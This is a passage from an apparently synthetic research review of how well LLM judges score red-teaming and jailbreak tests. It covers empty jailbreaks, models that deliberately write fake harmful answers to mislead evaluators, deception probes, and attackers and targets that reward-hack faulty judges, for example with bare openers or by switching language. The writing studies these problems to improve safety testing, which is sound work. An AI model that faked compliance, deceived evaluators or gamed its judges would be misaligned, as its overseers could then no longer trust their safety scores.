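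Changing the definition of harm can have too little effect on judges' verdicts. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly on whether users' requests were safe. Removing the safety policy from the instructions hardly changed the judges' accuracy. The researchers then tried two altered policies, one that reversed the usual treatment of two subjects and one that classed even neutral mentions of sensitive subjects as unsafe. In their multilingual test set, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did.

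The judges appear to have understood the new policies better than their "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts suggest. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but asked the judges to sort requests into "1" and "2" instead, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to make a model apply the idea of harm it learned in training. A company that writes its own policy into the instructions may therefore get verdicts that largely reflect the policy of the judge's developer.

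*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges of AI agents' behaviour and found that cosmetic rewording of the policy affected their verdicts about as strongly as real changes to its content. The finding held for a frontier-scale judge.

Some answers are hard to classify under any short definition. In Bin Safi's study, a target asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it. Counting such answers as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points with Claude Opus 5 as judge, but barely changed the share of compliant answers. This ambiguity therefore affects a study's success rate much more if the study counts every non-refusal as a success than if it counts only compliant answers.

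### Which errors remain in stronger judges?

The strongest recent models miss far less than Gao's small ones did. Bin Safi collected human labels for a sample of answers from two targets, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared them with eight judges' verdicts on the same answers. The table gives the share of answers counted as compliant, weighted to represent all 900 answers from each target.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B as target | Gemma 3 12B as target |
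|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.5% | 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.5% | 19.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 25.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.4% | 23.2% |
| People | 27.1% | 28.2% |

Size alone does not explain the judges' ranking, since gpt-oss-20b matches or beats the much larger gpt-oss-120b and does much better than Llama 3.3 70B. Even without the three smallest judges, the highest reported rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest across the study's four sets of answers.

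All eight judges counted fewer successes than people did, but part of the gap probably comes from differences in their instructions. The human readers were asked whether the user got what they requested, even briefly, while the judges were told to look for specific, actionable help. The human figures are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 22–32% and 19–41%. Claude Opus 5's rate falls within both intervals, so this sample does not show that it misses harm.

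A judge can agree with another judge on most answers while completely failing to find harm. Llama 3.1 8B's labels matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's on 78% of Gemma 3 12B's 900 answers, even though Llama labeled none of them compliant. Labeling every answer a refusal would have given 72% agreement, because most of the answers were refusals.

Some direct evidence suggests that recent judges agree well with people. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 3 and three people rated the severity of harm in models' reasoning and final answers. For final answers, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.78 between two people. But the sample had only 80 items, and the researchers balanced it across kinds of failure, so the result is weak evidence of how well judges agree with people on the long runs of refusals and near misses that make up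 a typical red-teaming test.

Capable judges can also err towards false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep memories between tasks, used the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its judge and had a person check its verdicts. Among 855 answers written with access to memory, the judge missed only 2 of the 177 unsafe ones but flagged 112 of the 678 safe ones. It would have reported 34% of the answers as unsafe, when 21% were.

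Even judges doing the same task can err in opposite directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' answers respect human rights, Grok and Gemini missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while another judge did the opposite. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from grading some answers, disproportionately those that contained violations. If testers leave these answers out, the tested model will look safer than it is.

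## Can a judge tell a usable harmful answer from a fake one?

Suppose a user asks how to post a fake restaurant review without the review site catching it. The target can respond in five ways.

| Kind of answer | Example | Did the target fail to refuse? | Does the answer help the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It declines | No | No |
| Compliance without content | It agrees, then advises writing a believable review and not getting caught | Yes | No |
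| Honest but wrong attempt | It recommends a trick as reliable, but the site's filters catch it | Yes | No |
| Deliberately flawed answer | It recommends the same trick, knowing that the filters will catch it | Yes | No |
| Usable answer | It recommends a trick that works | Yes | Yes |

The third and fourth answers can be identical word for word. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) notes that a judge that sees only the answer cannot tell deliberate misinformation from an honest mistake. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also sorts answers into five kinds, but it groups all wrong answers together and divides the empty ones into irrelevant and unhelpful.

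A judge is right to flag the middle three if the test measures how often the target fails to refuse, but they are false positives if it measures how much help a wrongdoer gets.

### The case for each criterion

Some requests call for a refusal however poor the answer would be. Wu and colleagues favour measuring usable harm, but make an exception for sexual material involving children, routes to weapons of mass destruction and threats against identifiable people. A failed refusal also matters for later models, since an attack that gets a muddled answer from a weak model may get a correct one from its successor. Refusal is also easier to judge, because a reader can usually see whether the target refused without knowing whether its advice works.

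Some argue for measuring usable harm because a wrongdoer needs an answer that works, and counting empty answers can lead developers to prioritize the wrong attacks. Of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues compared, translating requests into rarely used languages ranked first under phrase matching but last under their detailed grading instructions. Persuasive rewording ranked first under those instructions, at 52.7%, down only slightly from 62.0% under phrase matching. A developer who could fix only one weakness would therefore choose differently depending on the measure.

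When a judge scores answers by usable harm, a target model can score well because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The judge can also miss the harm a user might do by combining partial help from several answers that each look useless.

Deliberately flawed answers are also hard to score under the refusal criterion. The target model has not refused, but it has detected a harmful request and withheld useful help, which is most of what refusal training is meant to achieve.

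### The "empty jailbreak"

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) checked an earlier paper's claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. That paper had printed the beginning of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues reran the attack and read the full answers. Most were vague or incoherent, and the bomb answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

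They built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a judge that scores each answer as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the other two from 1 to 5, and the method rescales them to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that agrees to help but is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

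Five hired raters scored 1,361 answers on the same scale. Phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and the grading instructions published with PAIR overrated them by 0.15. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both within 0.02 of the raters' average.

Souly and colleagues also found that attacks can make the target model less capable. They applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so any change in its answers had to come from ability, not willingness. They then gave GPT-4o ordinary multiple-choice questions with the attacks applied. In both tests, the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers.

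StrongREJECT largely solved the problem of empty answers, but it grades answers on whether they are convincing, not whether they are correct. Souly and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing requests for which anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. On more specialised requests, a convincing answer can easily be wrong.

### Honest mistakes

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often attacks lead to wrong answers by using questions with known solutions. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, then attacked them. They also made a dataset called EvilMath by rewording school arithmetic to be about subjects such as smuggling or explosives, which triggers a model's existing refusals but leaves the sums unchanged. The jailbreak tax is

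(normal accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / normal accuracy

where the second accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but gets only 45% of its answers right after an attack, the tax is 50%.

Attacks that overcame refusals at similar rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Filling the prompt with example conversations reduced it only a little, while attacks that substantially rewrite the request, such as PAIR, reduced it by up to 92% on mathematics. A judge that counts any attempt at an answer as a success would rate these attacks about equally.

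The jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when it is jailbroken, appears to be disappearing in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. The loss shrank as the models became more capable, and Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses were larger on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning and in a preliminary test of the models as agents. The safeguards on Anthropic's deployed models would block most of the 28 jailbreaks, but at least one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, gets past them and caused no meaningful loss. Developers therefore can't assume that a jailbroken model will give bad advice.

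An answer can also be fake without any intention to protect anyone. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes models that lost their refusals through reinforcement learning and then pretended to comply with requests whether or not they could carry them out. One claimed to have completed an action it had no means of taking. When the researchers asked about things that don't exist, these models made up information nearly every time. Further training to admit when a task was impossible reduced the pretence but left the models willing to help with harmful requests.

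### When models can choose to fake

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, studied answers that are wrong on purpose. They gave more than 80 models harmful requests from a collection called ClearHarm and told each model to give up exactly one of three values:

- honesty, by pretending to comply and giving a useless answer
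- helpfulness, by refusing
- harmlessness, by really complying

The instructions contained a worked example of each option. The model reasoned in private, stated its choice and then wrote the answer. The stated choice let the researchers tell a deliberate fake from a poor attempt without checking the chemistry.

Many models faked answers instead of refusing, but closely related models behaved differently. Grok 3 was mostly honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often faked. In the Gemini family, faking increased with each generation and with size. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on faked 19% of the time, compared with 2% for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never faked.

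Panfilov and colleagues found no clear cause of faking. Across 41 models, the correlation between faking and general capability was weak (0.21) and could easily be due to chance. Switching reasoning on or off made no significant difference across four sizes of Qwen3, and neither did the stage of training in two other model families. Models that faked more were not more likely to lie on a separate honesty test, though this comparison covered only nine models.

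These rates measure a preference among three options that the researchers supplied. The instructions also included an argument for each option, and the example of faking contained a long argument that refusals teach attackers what to avoid. Panfilov and colleagues consider the arguments balanced but accept that other wording might change the results.

### When researchers tell models to fake

In a second experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed the models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed the refusals and gave the rest to eight judges. The table shows some of the average scores, where 1 means the judge rated every fake fully harmful.

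| Model writing the fakes | StrongREJECT | HarmScore | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | Average of all eight judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
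| Nemotron Nano 4B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes, although GPT-5 was a clear exception. Kimi-K2 almost never chose to fake in the first experiment, yet its fakes had the highest average score, so a model's rate of faking does not reliably indicate its ability to write convincing fakes.

StrongREJECT and HarmScore did badly even though their developers designed them to separate compliance from accuracy. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and a good fake is both. Running it on a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, did not fix this. Llama Guard gave the lowest scores overall, but Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it tends to miss harm of every kind, so it flags few fakes as well.

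If a target model refuses 70% of harmful requests, gives fake answers to 20% and gives usable answers to 10%, a judge that counts the fakes as successes will report an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% rather than 10%. The developer can't tell from the verdicts how much of that 30% is fake, because the judge gives fake and usable answers the same verdict.

### Why human reviewers have the same problem

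In one example from Panfilov and colleagues, QwQ-32B describes how to make two chemicals that don't exist. A chemist would notice at once, but most reviewers would see a detailed recipe with plausible names and mark it as harmful.

Nikolić and colleagues point out that judging the quality of dangerous instructions takes considerable expertise. This need for expertise also makes agreement with human raters a weaker check on a judge. If the raters can't tell a good recipe from a bad one either, high agreement may only mean that they and the judge find the same answers convincing.

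### Checking the facts

A judge could look up the claims in an answer instead of relying on how it reads. Wu and colleagues built SEAV, a judge that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each, checks that the order makes sense and then scores whether someone could follow the procedure. They tested it on 154 of the answers from Panfilov and colleagues' first experiment that models had written after choosing to fake a harmful answer. All the judges in the table ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

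| Judge | Share of fakes it called successful attacks |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES, which scores an answer part by part | 79.2% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| General model with grading instructions | 57.8% |
| The same, with web search | 57.1% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

Adding web search to an existing judge made almost no difference. SEAV did better by checking each step, but still accepted 65 of the 154 fakes (42.2%). With GLM-5 as the underlying model and a different search service, it accepted 18.2%, so the choice of model may matter as much as the method.

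SEAV and StrongREJECT were almost equally accurate on 262 ordinary answers with human labels, at 91.6% and 92.0%. Validating them only on ordinary answers would therefore have missed the gap between them on fakes.

Nobody checked that each of the 154 answers was wrong. A model writing a harmless fake may include correct and dangerous details by accident, so some of SEAV's apparent errors could be correct verdicts. SEAV can also accept vague answers. In a spot check on everyday how-to instructions, it passed steps such as "drill a hole" that left out details a reader would need.

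Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to answers that four existing datasets had labelled as successful attacks. It rejected 26 of 51 in one, 17 of 49 in another and 15 of 68 in a third, but none of 77 in the fourth. These rejections don't prove that the original labels were wrong. SEAV also costs about 20 cents per answer, which becomes expensive when an attacker makes hundreds of thousands of attempts.

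Liu and colleagues compare each answer with a list of what a full answer should contain. When they read the answers themselves, they found that GPT-4 judges had overstated success by 27% on average. But GPT-3.5 Turbo writes the lists, so an answer can count as incorrect because it disagrees with an old model's knowledge.

### Reading the model's activations

Another approach is to look for signs of deception inside the target. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of what a model is doing from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Panfilov and colleagues trained theirs on 306 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same true statement, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but one included an instruction to act as an honest person and the other an instruction to act as a dishonest one. The probe learned which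 direction in the activations separated the honest prompts from the dishonest ones. It scores a new answer by rating every token and averaging the ratings.

To test the probe, the researchers needed answers that were certainly deceptive. They first found arithmetic problems that each model could solve in a harmless version, then gave it the EvilMath version of the same problems, with instructions to mislead anyone asking a harmful question. If the model then got a problem wrong, it had probably done so on purpose.

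The probe separated QwQ-32B's deliberate errors from its correct answers with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It scored 0.80 for Nemotron-32B and 0.73 for Qwen3-32B, but only about 0.1 for Qwen3-4B, which produced four deliberate errors. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose which layer of each model to read using the same problems they used to score the probe.

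The probe flagged more than 99% of the fake answers that three 32-billion-parameter models gave to ClearHarm requests, and less than 5% of their answers to harmless requests. This comparison doesn't show whether the probe was detecting deception or a harmful subject, but a smaller experiment suggests it was detecting deception. Panfilov and colleagues ran GCG against Qwen3-32B on 50 requests, once with instructions to fake and once with an ordinary safety prompt. Among the answers that the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful, the probe marked 96% of those from the faking version as deceptive and classed those from the other version as honest.

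They also added the probe's direction to QwQ-32B's activations while it was writing. Depending on the sign and strength, this lowered the share of deliberate errors on EvilMath to 5% or raised it to 96%. The direction therefore seems to help produce the deception, not merely accompany it.

Reading the model's written reasoning worked about as well as the probe. GPT-5, given both the reasoning and the answer, matched the probe's 0.96 on QwQ-32B and nearly matched its average across eight models (0.47 against the probe's 0.49). The reasoning usually included a plan to deceive. A judge that sees only the final answer can use neither the reasoning nor the probe.

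A probe detects whether a model intends to mislead, not whether its answer is usable. Panfilov and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to harmful arithmetic without being told to. It often planned a false answer in its reasoning, then gave the right one anyway. The probe still reported deception, so a tester relying on it would have dismissed correct answers as fakes. A tester could also accept an honest mistake as a correct answer, because the probe would have no deception to detect. A probe can help separate the third and fourth kinds of answer in the first table, but a tester still has to check whether the answer works.

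### How often do models fake without being asked?

Nobody has published a rate for how often models put deliberate errors in answers that appear to comply with harmful requests. Panfilov and colleagues cite reports from a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The reports describe "nuanced redirects", where a model seemed to go along with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer, and the automated judge misclassified it. OpenAI says that, after accounting for the judge's errors, Claude models did about as well as its own o3 in one jailbreak scenario. Other researchers have seen Claude 3 Opus pretend to accept a request and then give unhelpful information. These cases show that answers which only appear to comply occur in real tests, but a redirect need not contain anything false.

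The closest thing to a controlled test used a version of QwQ-32B that Panfilov and colleagues had trained to give fake answers to harmful arithmetic problems. The model also faked answers on other subjects, without being instructed to deceive. When asked how to turn household tools into weapons, it planned a false answer and then recommended oven mitts, rubber bands and padded storage cases. The probe also worked on this model's arithmetic. But because the model was trained to fake, its rate of faking is not evidence of how often ordinary models do so.

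Measuring the rate of faking would require running probes or reading the full reasoning during ordinary red teaming, with instructions that don't mention faking. Outside researchers can do this for open models, but only the developers have the activations for the leading closed models.

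## How can an attacker earn reward without causing harm?

A judge's errors matter more when an attacker's search or training selects for them. An attacker that sends thousands of prompts and stops at the first "harmful" verdict, or that trains on those verdicts, collects more false positives than a random sample of answers would contain. This is judge exploitation, and it can happen unintentionally. *A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes an implicit form, in which the attacker makes so many attempts that it gets a false positive by chance, from an explicit form, in which the judge's score guides the search and the attacker can learn the judge's errors.

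### Collecting false positives by repetition

Suppose a target never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags each harmless answer with probability f. If the judge's errors are independent, the first section's formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one false positive in N answers:

1 − (1 − f)^N

| False positive rate f | 1 attempt | 90 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
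| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 8.6% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 60% | almost 100% |

Best-of-N allows up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe target appear to fail on 63% of requests. Ordinary validation cannot rule out errors this rare, because even a judge with ten times that error rate has a 74% chance of making no mistakes on 300 harmless answers.

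The independence assumption often fails, because a judge may repeatedly misread answers to one request and never misread answers to another. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers on one request in every hundred, and none on the rest. Its average false positive rate is still 0.0001, but after 10,000 attempts at each request, only about 1% of requests have a false positive, rather than 63%. If errors within each request are independent, variation between requests can only lower the share of requests with a false positive. But rerunning the test would produce false successes on the same requests.

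The target's safety affects how many of the reported successes are false. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of drawing a harmful answer, which the judge always recognises. The search stops at the first flagged answer, and the chance that this answer is harmless is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

With f = 0.0001, false positives make up 1% of reported successes for a target that gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, 50% for once in 10,000, and 91% for once in 100,000. The judge's reports of success therefore become less reliable as the target gets safer. Human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that false positives account for much of Best-of-N's reported success.

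### When the judge's score guides the attacker

GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG that also uses the judge's verdicts during the search, can explicitly exploit the judge by settling on a string that produces harmless answers the judge marks as harmful. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can do the same, and it retains what it has learned for later requests.

An attacker cannot learn every kind of error, however. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of language models and the imperfect checkers that reward them, mostly in mathematics and other reasoning tasks. They separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. In red-teaming terms, if errors are random, the average reward for a harmful answer exceeds the average for a harmless one by

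J = recall − false positive rate

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each attack with others in its group, so false rewards that every attack is equally likely to receive cancel out on average. This leaves J, the gap between the judge's recall and its false positive rate. The invented judge in the first section has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.5%, so its J is 0.625. The attacker would still learn to make successful attacks, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. It would learn nothing if J were 0, and would learn to favor attacks that fail if J were negative.

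Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained on correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. Systematic errors can do far more damage at much lower rates, because a model can learn to produce the feature that triggers them.

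### Exploits that designers have had to block

An attacker can exploit the reward by swapping its assigned request for an easier one. If the judge scores only how harmful the answer is, an attacker assigned a phishing email might earn full reward for drawing out an insult. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) warns that training on the judge's score alone can cause attackers to drift toward easier requests in this way.

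Song and colleagues discourage drift by multiplying the harm score by the answer's fit with the original request:

½ · a · (κ + δ)

Here a is the fit, κ is how far the answer complies in a risky way, and δ is its level of detail, all from 0 to 1. An off-topic answer with a = 0.1, κ = 0.9 and δ = 0.9 earns only 0.09. A milder, on-topic answer with a = 0.9, κ = 0.6 and δ = 0.5 earns about 0.50.

In principle, the formula can give a harmless answer substantial reward even if the judge scores every part of it correctly. A fully detailed answer that fits the request perfectly but has no risk earns 0.5, which is enough to pass the 0.45 threshold for CoFiBreak's diversity rewards. Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted a similar reward, which has the same weakness because an answer only has to be on topic and either harmful or detailed.

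Designers have tried other ways to keep attackers on the assigned request:

- *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* gives extra reward for preserving the original intent when rewording a request.
- *CHASE* (2026), another method for training an attacker and a target together, has a separate judge score how faithful the reworded request is.
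- *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety* compares the attack with the request before querying the target, which saves the cost of answers that it would only discard. A strict cutoff could also reject good attacks, since a heavily disguised request may look unlike the original.

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) tested one such check in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. Their attacker, DialTree, explores several branches of a conversation during training, and a classifier removes those that drift off topic. When the attacker was trained without this check, its success rate fell from 71.5% to 61.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, from 70.5% to 63.5% against Gemma 2 9B and from 86.5% to 83.0% against Mistral 7B. Some of this drop may come from wasted exploration rather than false rewards.

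#### Answering the request itself

An attacker can also write the harmful content itself and have the target repeat it. For example, it can write a fake restaurant review and ask the target to translate it into Spanish. The judge correctly identifies a fake review in the target's answer and reports a success, even though the target only translated a review the attacker already had.

Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as translation, because the user learns nothing materially new. They also reject attacks that do not resemble a plausible user conversation. *CHASE* instructs its attacker not to include answers or operational details.

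Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a common failure in multi-turn training. They look for code blocks, headings and numbered lists, which suggest that the attacker is answering the request, and set its reward for prompt quality to zero if they find any. This check could miss an answer in plain prose. It also doesn't affect the separate reward for the target's harmful answer, so the exploit may still earn some reward, though less than before.

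#### Switching language

A target that trains alongside the attacker can also exploit the judge, because it earns reward when the judge finds no harm and so can gain from false negatives. For example, it could answer an English request in another language that the judge handles less well. To discourage this, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the target no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer are non-Latin. This rule would catch a switch to Russian or Chinese but not to French.

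A target that learned such an exploit would look safer during training than it was. The exploit would also impair the attacker's training, because attacks that really worked would earn no reward.

Many of these safeguards are models, so an attacker may learn to exploit their errors too. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes more generally that safety classifiers are as vulnerable to adversarial inputs and reward hacking as other machine-learning models. Novelty rewards give the attacker another score to exploit.

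### What training against a faulty judge can do

The clearest experiments involve mathematics and general reasoning rather than red-teaming. In them, the model in training answers questions, and a judge compares each answer with a reference solution and rewards a match.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers shrank to openers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning or result, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the model's outputs ended up as only "Thought Process:".

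Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted "Thought process:" as correct.

| Judge | Factual and commonsense questions | Open-ended reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.2% |
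| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Larger judges were not reliably safer, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted the phrase far more often than Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Removing the question from the judge's instructions helped substantially.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained two Qwen models as judges. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to 160,000 existing examples. The 7B version accepted "Thought process:" on 0% of the factual questions and 2.0% of the open-ended ones, and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But the test was offline, as Gupta and Joshi point out, so it did not show whether a model training against the new judge would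 find a different weakness.

#### The kind of error matters more than its rate

In a controlled study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers made a checker for arithmetic accept wrong answers that contained a specific trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the trained model ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opener "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger gave too little advantage over ordinary answers.

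False positives can also raise the training reward without making the model more accurate. In another study, faulty software tests accepted some incorrect programs. The model's training reward rose by 8.4 points, but its accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, and the false positives did not increase over 800 training steps. Whether training collapses can also depend on chance. In one study, five of ten repeats of the same training against one judge collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

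### Which errors can a model reach?

A model can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the misjudged answer and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share showing the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

Training used 256 answers per step. If 2% of those answers are a lone "{" and the judge accepts 60% of them, the model earns about 3.1 false rewards per step. A phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that makes up only 0.5% of answers earns about 1.2. The lone "{" is therefore the more likely exploit, even though the judge accepts the phrase more often.

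Lyu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with seven different judges. They looked for 14 known kinds of empty or manipulative answer, but the untrained model produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses. They therefore added examples to the model's fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest frequency in only two. In three runs without planted examples, the model did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps.

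In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were planted, far more than ordinary data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six smaller tests in which two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different outcomes, and exposure predicted the outcome correctly in all six. But exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in three of the six runs the other pattern later took over.

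A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% was exploited in one of three. In two runs, a rule that rejected the previously successful pattern delayed the start of exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because another pattern took its place.

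Newer judges have fewer weaknesses but can still have a large one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, but it accepted no other pattern on more than 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems.

#### From mathematics to red teaming

In the mathematics experiments, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When few answers in a GRPO group are correct, a falsely rewarded answer gets an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Similarly, if a well-defended target resists every attack in a group, a single attack wrongly judged successful gets the same large advantage as a lone real success. Attackers may therefore be most likely to learn a judge's errors when the target is safest, although the experiments did not test this directly.

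Red teaming also adds a step that may prevent the attacker from exploiting some of the judge's errors. A model training on mathematics writes the text that the judge reads, but an attacker writes only the prompt, so it has to find one that leads the target to give a misjudged answer. For example, the target is unlikely to reply to a harmful request with a lone "{".

In Davis and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 12B often mistook generic refusals for compliance. Because targets refuse constantly, an attacker trained with this model as its judge would earn false rewards from the first update. Random errors would mostly slow the attacker's learning, but if the judge misread only certain kinds of refusal, such as those that restate the request, the attacker could learn prompts that elicit them.

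### Is a separate judge enough?

A common reply is that reward earned without causing harm doesn't matter if a different judge scores the finished attacker and people check some of that judge's verdicts. In DialTree, for example, Guo and colleagues used a small classifier, HarmAug-Guard, to reward the attacker in training, then had GPT-4o score the final tests from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as a success. The attacker succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across 12 targets, compared with about 37% for the best earlier method.

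Three experts also rated 132 prompt–answer pairs from 30 randomly chosen conversations. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.747, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues argue that the separate judge can limit the effect of reward hacking. This is somewhat convincing here, since an attacker that had only learned HarmAug-Guard's quirks would probably not do this well under a strict score from an unrelated judge.

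A separate test judge corrects the success count only if it rejects the training judge's false positives. Suppose the training judge flags 100 answers, but only 60 are harmful. The test judge flags all 60, and its false positive rate on ordinary harmless answers is 5%. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, it also flags two of the other 40, for a total of 62 successes. If it shares the training judge's weakness and flags 24 of them, the total is 84. Validation on ordinary answers would show the same 5% rate in both cases, because it doesn't include answers that training has selected for being easy to misjudge.

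In Zhao and colleagues' results, Llama 3 70B would be a poor check on a model trained against Qwen2.5-72B, because it accepted the same bare opener at least 73% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet would reject nearly all of those answers. Llama and Qwen come from different developers, so using another company's judge does not guarantee different errors.

Safety judges share errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges on human-labelled answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of attack and target. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of answers overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors were independent, the two accuracy rates would be about the same. Some of the drop may come from mistaken human labels, which would make every correct judge look wrong, but a second check of 90 labelling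 assignments found 95% agreement.

Adding judges may help less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that their verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. In another study they review, models trained against reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the "gold" judge, which was meant to provide the trusted score.

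#### What spot checks can catch

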